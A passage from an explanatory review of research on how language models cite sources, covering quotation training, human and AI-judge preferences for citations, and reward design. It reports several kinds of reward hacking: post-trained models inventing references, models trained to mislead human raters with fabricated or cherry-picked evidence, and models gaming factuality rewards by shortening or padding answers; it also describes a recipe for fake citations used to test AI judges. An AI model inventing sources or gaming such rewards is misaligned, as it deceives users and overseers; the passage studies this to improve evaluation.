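| Avoiding a question | Some human demonstrations do this | The model learns always to answer |
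| Answers to choose from | 64 | 16 |
| Text that raters judged for truth | Up to the first 50 tokens of the answer | The claim without its quotation |

WebGPT was freer to avoid questions, which explains part of the difference. 75% of its answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative, so 21% were true but uninformative. Some of these were empty answers that the 50-token limit caused by accident, and they counted as true.

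But this can't explain everything. At most 79% of WebGPT's answers were informative (54% were both true and informative, and 25% were false), so at least 68% of its informative answers were true, compared with 23% of GopherCite's.

Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT repeated fewer misconceptions because Bing's filtering and the labellers' instructions both steered it towards reliable sources. Bing's filtering is unlikely to be the whole reason, since GopherCite used Google. The rule on common knowledge may have helped too, because it let labellers accept obvious truths that no page stated.

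The scoring could also have made GopherCite look worse, because the raters judging truth saw only its claims. A reader who also sees the supporting quotation may realise that a false claim comes from a novel or an advertisement. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most, but training for support doesn't reliably make a model more truthful.

### When there is nothing true to quote

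Two of GopherCite's answers show how a false claim can pass as supported. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen burn banned books and the houses where people hide them.

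Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported, though their comments suggest they could see that such claims weren't literally true. The instructions required them to fail any answer they knew to be false, but the training examples hadn't included cases like these. Menick and colleagues think clearer guidance could narrow the gap.

"Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes" also identifies a deeper problem, which better guidance wouldn't solve. A model that has to quote can't support a true answer if no page states it. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain because it had found an article debunking the myth that they use only 10%. But it couldn't support the answer that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings if no page states this.

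Suppose someone asks whether the Harbour Museum is haunted. A ghost-tour website claims that the founder walks the galleries at night, and no page denies it. If 40% of raters accept the website as support for "yes", and none accept "no" without a quotation, training will favour "yes", even though most raters reject it. Allowing the model to reply "I don't know" might not help, because GopherCite gives that reply only when the reward score is low, and an answer that raters often accept may score well.

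Other true claims are also hard to support with one short quotation.

| Kind of claim | Example | Why one quotation isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | No US president has been an AI researcher | The reader would need every president's occupations |
| Statistic that nobody has published | Fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's plant articles contain the word "foam" | Someone has to count them |
| Conclusion from several facts | The Harbour Museum closes later than the art gallery | Each building's website gives only its own hours |
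| Claim about a body of research | Most studies find that the museum increases local trade | One study can't show what the others found |
| Disputed opinion | The museum's new wing is ugly | A quotation shows that one person thinks so, not whether others agree |

Menick and colleagues suggest using debate for denials, with an opposing model looking for a counterexample. They also say a list of trusted sources wouldn't be enough, because even good sources contain errors and no list could cover every subject.

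Later rewards make it easier for models to combine sources. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) uses separate rewards for correctness, citation recall and citation precision. Training with these rewards improved citation scores in most of the paper's tests, and correctness held steady or rose.

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trains search agents on questions that require several linked facts. The reward depends on whether the agent has identified the people or things involved, whether the cited pages support each fact, and whether the supported facts connect to the final answer. This helps with conclusions drawn from several facts, but the agent would still have nothing to cite for a denial that no page states.

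### Asking for quotations

Other methods encourage quotation directly. The simplest method changes only the prompt. Weller and colleagues added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and used their QUIP-Score to measure how much the models quoted from Wikipedia. The models had no access to documents, so any quotations came from memory.

The table shows results for ChatGPT on questions that people had typed into Google. ChatGPT wrote a short answer to each question, followed by an explanation. The researchers compared each answer with a list of correct ones and calculated the QUIP-Score of the explanation.

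| Addition to the question | QUIP-Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9% |
| An instruction to use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9% |
| A sentence introducing a direct quotation from Wikipedia | 33.8 | 27.6% |
| An instruction to use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6% |

The best prompt increased quotation and slightly improved accuracy. Another prompt, a sentence introducing a direct quotation, increased quotation a little but reduced accuracy by more than five points. An explanation can therefore contain more of Wikipedia's wording while the answer before it becomes less accurate.

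Another model had to complete the slogan of Smokey Bear, a character who warns Americans about forest fires. With the Wikipedia prompt, it replied "Only you can remember" and explained human memory. This explanation had a higher QUIP-Score than the one it gave with the ordinary prompt, but both answers were wrong.

### Training models to quote

Quote-Tuning, the method in *Verifiable by Design*, turns the QUIP-Score into a training signal:

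1. The model writes 32 answers to each question, without access to any documents.
2. A program calculates each answer's QUIP-Score against Wikipedia.
3. The program looks for two answers whose scores differ by more than 10 percentage points and whose lengths differ by less than 10%. It labels the higher-scoring one as preferred.
4. The model trains on these pairs.

The training uses direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. Let *y*⁺ be the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the other one. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model being trained writes *y* in response to the question, and π₀(*y*) the original model's probability. Training reduces

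loss = −log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))]),

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the original. The loss falls as the model becomes relatively more likely to write the preferred answer. Nothing in steps 2 to 4 checks whether either answer is true or even relevant. The quotations are likely to be relevant only because they occur in the model's own attempts to answer.

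For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, the QUIP-Score rose from 34.9 to 54.5. The researchers measured truth separately on TruthfulQA, using two GPT-3 models they had trained as judges. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, while the share that were informative fell from 92.0% to 89.5%. Among informative answers, the share that were true rose from 51% to 58%, so the model wasn't just avoiding more questions.

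In one case, the original model said that the sun looks yellow from space, and the trained model correctly said that it looks white. The researchers attribute gains like this to Wikipedia's reliability. This is plausible, but they didn't train a comparison model to quote less reliable sources. If the explanation is right, the same method could make a model less truthful when its sources are unreliable.

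The QUIP-Score also doesn't distinguish one long quotation from many short ones. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, address this problem in a system that answers from a supplied passage. For an answer of |*A*| tokens containing copied fragments *f* of length |*f*|,

coverage = Σ|*f*| / |*A*| and density = Σ|*f*|² / |*A*|.

If a ten-token answer contains one copied fragment of six tokens, its coverage is 0.6 and its density is 3.6. If it instead contains three copied fragments of two tokens each, its coverage is still 0.6 but its density is 1.2.

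Long and colleagues generated several answers to each of 365 questions. They filtered the answers for copying, support, relevance and fluency, and had an AI judge rank those that remained. They then trained the model on the resulting preferences, again using direct preference optimisation. When a dataset provided an answer key, they added its answer to the preferred response.

On ordinary passages, average accuracy across three models rose from 90.3% to 95.7%. On FaithEval's counterfactual questions, one trained Llama 3 model scored 92.8%, compared with 66.5% for the original model in FaithEval's own test. Long and colleagues also call this score "accuracy", but it measures agreement with a false passage, so at most 7.2% of the trained model's answers to those questions were true. They warn that the method can reproduce incorrect source material.

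The benefit also depended on having clear text to copy. On medical questions where experts easily agreed on what the evidence showed, the trained Llama 3 model scored 86.9%, compared with 75.5% for a prompting method without the training. On questions where the experts at first disagreed, the trained model scored 51.3% and the prompting method 48.9%. A Llama 3.1 model did slightly worse on these questions after training. Long and colleagues suggest that the passages for these harder questions may contain no fragment that settles the answer.

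## How the look of sourcing gets rewarded and learned

The people who rated WebGPT's and GopherCite's answers had the evidence in front of them and instructions for judging it. Ordinary users have no such instructions, and many AI judges can't open a link. They see an answer's links, quotation marks, reference list and number of citations. If developers turn these users' and judges' preferences into a reward, a model may be able to raise its score by improving these features alone. WebGPT's developers warned of one version of this, in which a model cherry-picks sources that raters will find convincing.

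This can happen only if raters reward answers for looking sourced and training passes that preference on to the model. There is better evidence that raters have this preference than that training passes it on.

### What people prefer

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, describe a website where anyone could put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and vote for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks and fitted a model of the form

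P(A wins) = σ(*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ + γ*z*),

where *s*ᴬ and *s*ᴮ are the overall strengths of the two systems, *z* is answer A's normalised lead on some feature, such as the number of citations, and σ converts the total to a probability. A positive γ means that voters tended to choose the answer with more of that feature.

For about 800 conversations, an AI pipeline compared each claim with the page it cited. If two systems are otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in citations that support their claims raises a system's chance of being preferred from 50% to 57.2% (coefficient γ = 0.29). The same lead in irrelevant citations raises it to 56.7% (γ = 0.27). A reward model that learned these preferences would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect.

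Some of the irrelevant citations came close to supporting the claim, such as a page on a related topic or a source that supported a slightly weaker claim, so a voter who opened the link might still have found it useful. Voters also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations, both relevant and irrelevant, so length may explain part of the pattern.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *SciArena*, in which 102 researchers voted on answers to questions about scientific literature. Each researcher had written at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training.

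| Feature | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | No clear effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the claims and marked down answers whose citations didn't. Their expertise could explain this, since a researcher may know what a cited paper found without opening it. But nobody has yet shown the same answers to both kinds of voter, and the two websites differed in other ways. In SciArena, both systems received the same 30 passages from scientific papers, and a program removed bold text, bullet points and other formatting, so voters had less to judge besides content. SciArena also put irrelevant and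 contradicting citations in one category, so some of the negative coefficient could come from the contradicting ones.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and added 169 comparisons from another dataset, ResearchQA. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they calculated as

diversity = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

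where *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. A lead of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points in SciArena, while the same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In ResearchQA the effects were larger, at +11.7 and −6.5 points.

Hou and colleagues found that the number of citations had a negative effect, while Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient in the same votes. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two analyses measure different things. Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of adding citations while holding diversity, length and content constant. For example, an answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and citing each paper twice raises the number of citations to eight but leaves the diversity at 2. People apparently liked a wider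 range of sources and disliked seeing the same ones repeated.

In ResearchQA, people also penalised mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A reader can spot a missing entry without opening any sources, but it takes much more work to detect an entry that looks complete and doesn't support the claim.

### What AI judges prefer

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four AI judges, which couldn't open the sources. The table shows how many percentage points a lead of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of winning by in SciArena.

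| Feature | Researchers | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3 | Skywork-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied citations | +1.8 | +7.5 | +5.2 | +6.2 | +7.0 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −2.1 | No clear effect | No clear effect | −12.8 |

All four judges favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, but they differed on how many citations they preferred. A developer who replaced Skywork-Critic with Gemma would remove a heavy penalty for extra citations, perhaps without noticing. In ResearchQA, none of the judges penalised mismatched reference lists as strongly as people did.

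The researchers then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text alone. Giving the references false years or scrambling the words of their titles made every judge less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Attaching the wrong link to each title makes the references useless to a reader who clicks on them, but it lowered the answer's chance of being chosen by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was clear for just two judges.

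Judges also penalised false past years more than future ones, although a future publication date is obviously impossible. Past years may have made the sources look old. *The Silent Judge* (2025) arbitrarily labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, then swapped the labels. In a set of creative-writing comparisons, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points toward whichever answer had the newer label, and Gemini's by 4. The judges also tended to favour answers arbitrarily attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, an AI or an unknown writer.

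Tests with added references have given mixed results. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) includes a recipe for inventing a book citation from a random surname, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title that suits the topic and a page number. Researchers attach such citations to answers to see whether an AI judge's verdict changes. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges treat references as a sign of quality whether or not they are relevant. But in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), adding references failed to sway GPT-4o-mini, even when the researchers chose five to seven of them to match GPT-4's own answer to the same question. GPT-4o-mini's explanations often gave "unnecessary" citations as a reason for a lower score. Because those references were real, the experiment tested the effect of padding an answer with citations rather than inventing them.

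A larger experiment suggests that a citation can make a model less likely to accept a claim. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims, each with a real citation, an invented one or none, and measured the models' error rates. An invented citation raised every model's error rate on true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The models were responding to claims rather than comparing answers, so the results apply only indirectly to AI judges.

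Khurana and colleagues describe this as susceptibility to authority, but a model that defers to citations should be more likely to accept a true claim. The three models with the largest increases, Llama 3.1, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also made fewer errors on false claims when those came with invented citations. A model that doubts any claim with an odd reference would reject more true claims and accept fewer false ones. Three other models made more errors on false claims, which looks more like deference, and one hardly changed. The cited journal's prestige and the cited author's apparent nationality made almost no difference to any of the models.

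How an AI judge responds to citations therefore depends on the model, so a developer has to measure it for the particular judge. The judge's agreement with people is a weak substitute. The best judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, chose the same answer as the researchers 65.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In a separate sample, pairs of researchers agreed 82% of the time.

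### Fake citations before and after post-training

A base model learns to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests whether post-training makes models invent more references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, filing the predictions and analysis plan before questioning any model.

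The main study used 12 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. There were four from each of three families of open models, with 8, 13 and 70 billion weights. The four were a base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version trained on preferences between answers, and the final release. None could search the web, so every citation came from memory.

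The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine, and fell into three equal groups:

- **Well known.** The right source exists and many people cite it, so a competent model should be able to name it.
- **Obscure.** The source exists, but few works cite it and the model is unlikely to have memorised it.
- **Unanswerable.** No such source exists, so any citation offered as the answer is a fake.

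Each checkpoint answered every question four times, each time with a different prompt. One prompt contained only the question. Another also asked for at least two citations, a third said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and the fourth asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. A program looked each citation up in databases, and an AI judge with web search examined those the program couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake, and as honest if it had no citations.

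In the obscure group, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the increase had already appeared in the versions further trained only to imitate example answers. The odds of a fabricated answer were about 10 times as high at that stage as for the base models, and 17 times as high at each of the next two stages.

The base models weren't more careful, however. A model that never cites anything gets a perfect score on this measure, and only 5% to 21% of the base models' answers contained any citation, compared with 76% to 84% for the final versions.

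### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply in the obscure group, where a real source exists but the model can't produce it. The tendency to fabricate should be strongest there if training has rewarded models for looking well sourced. If models invent references only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave much the same on obscure and unanswerable questions.

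The predicted concentration of fabrication in obscure questions didn't appear. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4, and the additional factor for obscure questions was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is consistent with no difference. With 12 checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Adding three more checkpoints raised that chance to 83%, and the factor for obscure questions fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction.

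This counts against the idea that models fabricate selectively, where the reward would be greatest, but less against the idea that they are rewarded for looking well sourced in general. A rater who never looks up a reference can't tell whether the question was well known, obscure or unanswerable, so their approval would encourage fake citations in all three groups. A rise across all three fits this simpler explanation, but it fits others just as well, and an explanation adopted after seeing the data deserves less confidence than one that predicted the result.

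### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping the same model. The table gives the estimated share of fabricated answers across all three groups.

| Checkpoints | Question alone | Question plus a request for two citations | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.5 |

The difference between the two changes was 47.8 points, and it was above 40 points in each of law, medicine and academic research. Answer length doesn't explain the difference, because post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a long answer.

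The fall among base models is less reliable than the rise among post-trained ones. When Naboulsi added the three checkpoints, one of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, much like a post-trained model. The difference between the two groups shrank to 41.5 points, although the rise among post-trained models hardly changed.

Part of that rise occurs because models give more citations when asked for them, and an answer with more citations has more chances to contain a fake, even if each one is no more likely to be fake. In the analysis of 15 checkpoints, asking for citations multiplied the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large for post-trained models as for base models. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced this ratio to 2.28. The adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of citation count from the rest of the request's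 effect, because the request itself increases the count.

The exact rates also depend on an imperfect judge. In a check of 150 citations, which Naboulsi labelled alone, the judge caught 78% of those labelled fake, and 78% of the citations it flagged as fake had that label. The original plan was to accept any citation matched in the databases, but only 12 of 20 such matches in the check were correct, so the judge re-examined the doubtful ones. Without that correction, the 47.8-point difference would be 33.5 points and the 28.4-point difference would be 12.6, but all the main conclusions would still hold. The study included no closed commercial models, so the rates don't describe today's leading systems.

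### A judge that counts citations

Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to see whether a careless judge would favour the output of post-trained models. Its four features were the number of citations, whether their format looked right, whether the authors looked plausible, and whether the journals looked plausible. None indicated whether a source existed. Naboulsi trained the model on answers from two of the families and tested it on the third, where it chose the final version's answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs.

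Nearly all of this preference came from the number of citations. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the rate was about 52%, and 856 of those pairs were ties. The experiment therefore shows that a judge who counts citations would favour the models that invent more of them, not that realistic-looking fakes fool a judge. The preference model was a stand-in built for the study, and developers' actual reward models may behave differently.

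### Invented and dead links

Web access should help, because a search tool gives a model real addresses to copy. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten commercial systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. They counted a link as dead if it returned an error or failed to connect, unless the page seemed to be blocking automated visitors. They then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had existed and gone offline, and they classed links without one as invented.

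Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead, including 3% to 13% classed as invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages classed as invented may have existed without anyone saving a copy.

| System | Dead links | Invented links |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
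| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

None of the dead links from GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o had an archived copy. A system that copies addresses from a search index should sometimes pick up a page that has since gone offline, as the Claude system and OpenAI's research agent did. Rao and colleagues therefore suspect that the GPT models generated some links instead of taking them from search results, but they couldn't inspect the systems to confirm it.

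Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight systems that only searched. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's invented a smaller share of its links than most of the search systems did, so these results don't show that longer research causes more invention. Gemini's agent gave the most links, about 113 per question, and had the highest rates of dead and invented links, so plentiful citations aren't necessarily reliable. These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

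Dead links turned out to be easy to reduce when Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of blocked pages and paywalls. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

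### Training that rewards convincing answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) changed the reward and examined what the model learned, which none of these studies did. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the main task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on a public chatbot website. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage.

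Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted more of their answers. With the first reward, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With the second, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming task with a different reward, it rose by 18.3 percentage points.

Sourcing helped make the wrong answers convincing. The models invented evidence before and after training, but before training it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of economic statistics. The person checking it agreed because the "statement and statistics" pointed to that answer. The trained models also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support the wrong choice, which could mislead even a person who looked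 them up.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found major bugs, including one that cut off part of the input. Without the relevant text, a model can still learn to sound persuasive, but it can't learn to answer correctly. They report one rerun in full, on the reading task with the general reward model. When they used a newer model and made small changes for realism, the misleading behaviour disappeared. When they also fixed the main bugs, training appeared to make the model much more accurate.

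As a check, Wen and colleagues had rewarded a model for correct answers instead of convincing ones. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the reward mattered, but the main experiment still had bugs. Chandna and colleagues say their evidence isn't comprehensive, and they didn't repeat the other two settings. The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. A narrower possibility remains: rewarding a model for convincing people may teach it to mislead them when it has no good way of being right.

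### Missing knowledge, obedience or reward for appearance

Missing knowledge is the simplest explanation for fake citations, and it must be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. A model that can't reproduce the right source generates something that resembles one, whereas a model that can reproduce it doesn't have to invent another. But this doesn't explain why the same model fabricates so much more often when someone asks it for citations, since the request doesn't change what information the model has. It also fits poorly with invented links from systems that could have copied real ones.

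The model's activations may even contain some information about which of its citations are fake. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the activations of an 8-billion-weight model as it processed its own citations. On new questions, the classifier ranked a random fake citation as more suspect than a random real one 89% of the time, and the difficulty of the question didn't account for this. A classifier can detect a pattern that the model doesn't use, so the result doesn't show that the model itself distinguishes fake citations from real ones. A second classifier, trained to separate true statements from false ones in general, did no better than chance on citations.

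Obedience explains more of the evidence. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, but a model without web access usually can't honestly supply two sources on an obscure case. A model that has learned to comply, but not when to refuse, will write two references anyway. This would explain the jump when models are asked for citations. It would also explain why most of the increase came from imitating example answers, before any training on preferences. Models also seem to follow instructions to be cautious about citing. Across all 12 checkpoints, 68% of answers to the question alone contained a citation, but only 32% did when the models were told that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.

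Voters in Search Arena favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, and post-trained models produce many fake citations, but the link between the two is unproven. In the model families Naboulsi studied, citations per answer rose by 53% to 75% between the second and third stages, when training on preferences began, as they would if training rewarded quantity. But the third stage differed from the second in other ways, and nobody has shown that the preferences used in that training favoured citations. The effect may also depend heavily on who does the rating, since the researchers who rated answers in SciArena marked down bad citations.

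The last two explanations overlap because developers teach obedience partly through rewards. If raters prefer an answer with two plausible references to an honest "I can't name a source", a model that learns to comply also learns to make its answers look sourced. Obedience seems to be the best-supported explanation for the effect of the request, though the effect also depends on the model lacking the knowledge. Reward for appearance is a plausible explanation but unproven.

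An experiment could separate these explanations by training two copies of one model from the same checkpoint. One copy would earn a reward for each citation it gives, and the other only for citations that exist. Both would then answer the same questions with the same request for sources. If only the first copy invented more references than it did before training, rewarding every citation would be the cause. If both did, the cause would have to be something they share, such as learning to comply. Naboulsi says the missing step is an experiment that changes the reward during training.

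## Designing a score or reward that copying cannot satisfy

Several research groups have changed the reward so that copying, guessing and empty citation score lower. Most of the changes helped, but each leaves a model some other way to score well without being truthful.

### Citation credit only for correct answers

One approach is to give credit for citations only when the final answer is right. *Chaining the Evidence* does this for search agents, using training questions with known answers. A language model first divides each question into the separate facts that an agent would need to establish. Let *R*ₒ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Let *R*ᵣ be the share of those facts that the cited pages support and that connect to the answer, divided by the best share among the agent's attempts at the same question. The reward is

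*R* = (1 − α)*R*ₒ + α*R*ₒ*R*ᵣ, with α = 0.3.

A correct answer earns 0.7 without supporting citations and up to 1 with them. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are.

The table averages a 4-billion-weight model's scores on four sets of hard search questions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitating example answers only | 30.3 |
| Then rewarding correct answers | 28.7 |
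| Then rewarding correct answers, with citation credit for correct ones only | 36.6 |
| The same, without checking that the facts connect to the answer | 31.9 |
| Then rewarding correct answers, with citation credit for all answers | 27.1 |

Giving citation credit to every answer, right or wrong, was worse than giving none. The training method compares several attempts at a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt is wrong, the wrong answer with the best citations scores above average, so the agent learns to produce more like it. Without the connection check, agents learned to find people or places that matched one of the facts but had nothing to do with the answer.

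The check reads at most 20 cited links, so an agent gains nothing by citing hundreds. But an agent that remembers the right answer can still earn full credit by finding pages that agree with it afterward. The judge also pools all the cited pages, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence can pass. The biggest limitation is that the method needs an answer key.

### Raising a factuality score by saying less

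A developer without an answer key can check each claim in an answer against search results. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes how models at Meta exploited this kind of reward. The models answered from memory, and a program split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence.

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. An answer with only one safe fact scores 100%, while a detailed answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 90%. When researchers trained a Llama model to imitate its own most precise answers, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

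Rewarding the number of supported claims discourages short answers but encourages irrelevant ones. When asked who Leon Wildes is, one model replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question with the same Wikipedia article and score very highly for both precision and detail.

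Their reward therefore has three parts:

*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*,

where *W* is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and the judge's preference matter. In the table, the last column gives the share of comparisons in which a different, stronger judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

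| What the reward includes | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

An evaluator who saw only the precision figures would choose the reward that produced the least helpful answers. Rewarding precision alone didn't reduce the number of supported claims here, possibly because of the 1 added to *T* to avoid dividing by zero. With the added 1, an answer with one correct claim scores 0.5 and an answer with ten scores 0.91, so very short answers no longer have an advantage.

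Adding the judge's preference prevents much of the padding but brings back the judge's biases, including any bias toward answers that look well sourced. Using a different judge for the final test guards against the training judge's quirks, but not against biases the two judges share. The study had no human ratings to check this.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model that doesn't know an answer should be able to admit it without scoring lower than a model that guesses. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if an AI judge finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 if the judge finds one. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1. The model answers from memory, and only the judge sees the documents.

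On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model answered 71.2% of the questions wrongly before training and 26.8% after. The trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made it guess, it did as well as before training, so training hadn't removed the answers from the model.

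A model could maximize this reward by always declining to answer, because declining earns 1 and answering earns *p* on average, where *p* is the model's probability of being right. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model prevents this. When the researchers weakened the penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers.

A developer could instead give "I don't know" a reward of *a*, somewhere between 0 and 1. Answering would then have the higher expected reward only when *p*, the probability of being right, is greater than *a*. With *a* = 0.6, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. The usual reward for correct answers sets *a* to 0, so guessing never earns less than saying "I don't know".

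A false claim can also get a full score if the retrieved documents don't mention its subject, and a single false document can make a true answer fail.

A model answering from supplied documents should answer when they contain the answer and decline when they don't. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, test this by asking the same question twice, once with enough evidence and once after removing or changing a key fact. Of 39 models, 35 were substantially more likely to answer without enough evidence than to decline when they had it.

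They then trained models with a reward that, when evidence was missing, was 1 for declining and −1 for answering. When the evidence was sufficient, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0 and declining earned −1. The table shows how the choice of training examples affected a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The questions needed either one fact or several linked facts.

| Training examples | Several facts: answered without enough evidence | Several facts: declined despite enough evidence | One fact: answered without enough evidence | One fact: declined despite enough evidence |
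|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Enough evidence only for questions needing several facts | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Enough evidence only for questions needing one fact | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Every question both with and without enough evidence | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

In the second and third rows, the model apparently learned to recognise the kind of question instead of checking the evidence. It would score highly on a test with the same imbalance as the training data. Asking every question with and without the evidence, in both training and testing, removes this shortcut.

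The reward also penalises a true answer from memory that isn't in the passage. That suits a tool for reading contracts, but a general assistant could reasonably give the answer and say that it isn't in the document.

### Weighing the quality of sources

A score can count a claim for less if its source is less reliable. Let *S*ᵢ be 1 if the cited text supports claim *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *w*ᵢ be the estimated share of claims from that kind of source that are true. For *N* claims,

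score = Σ *S*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / *N*.

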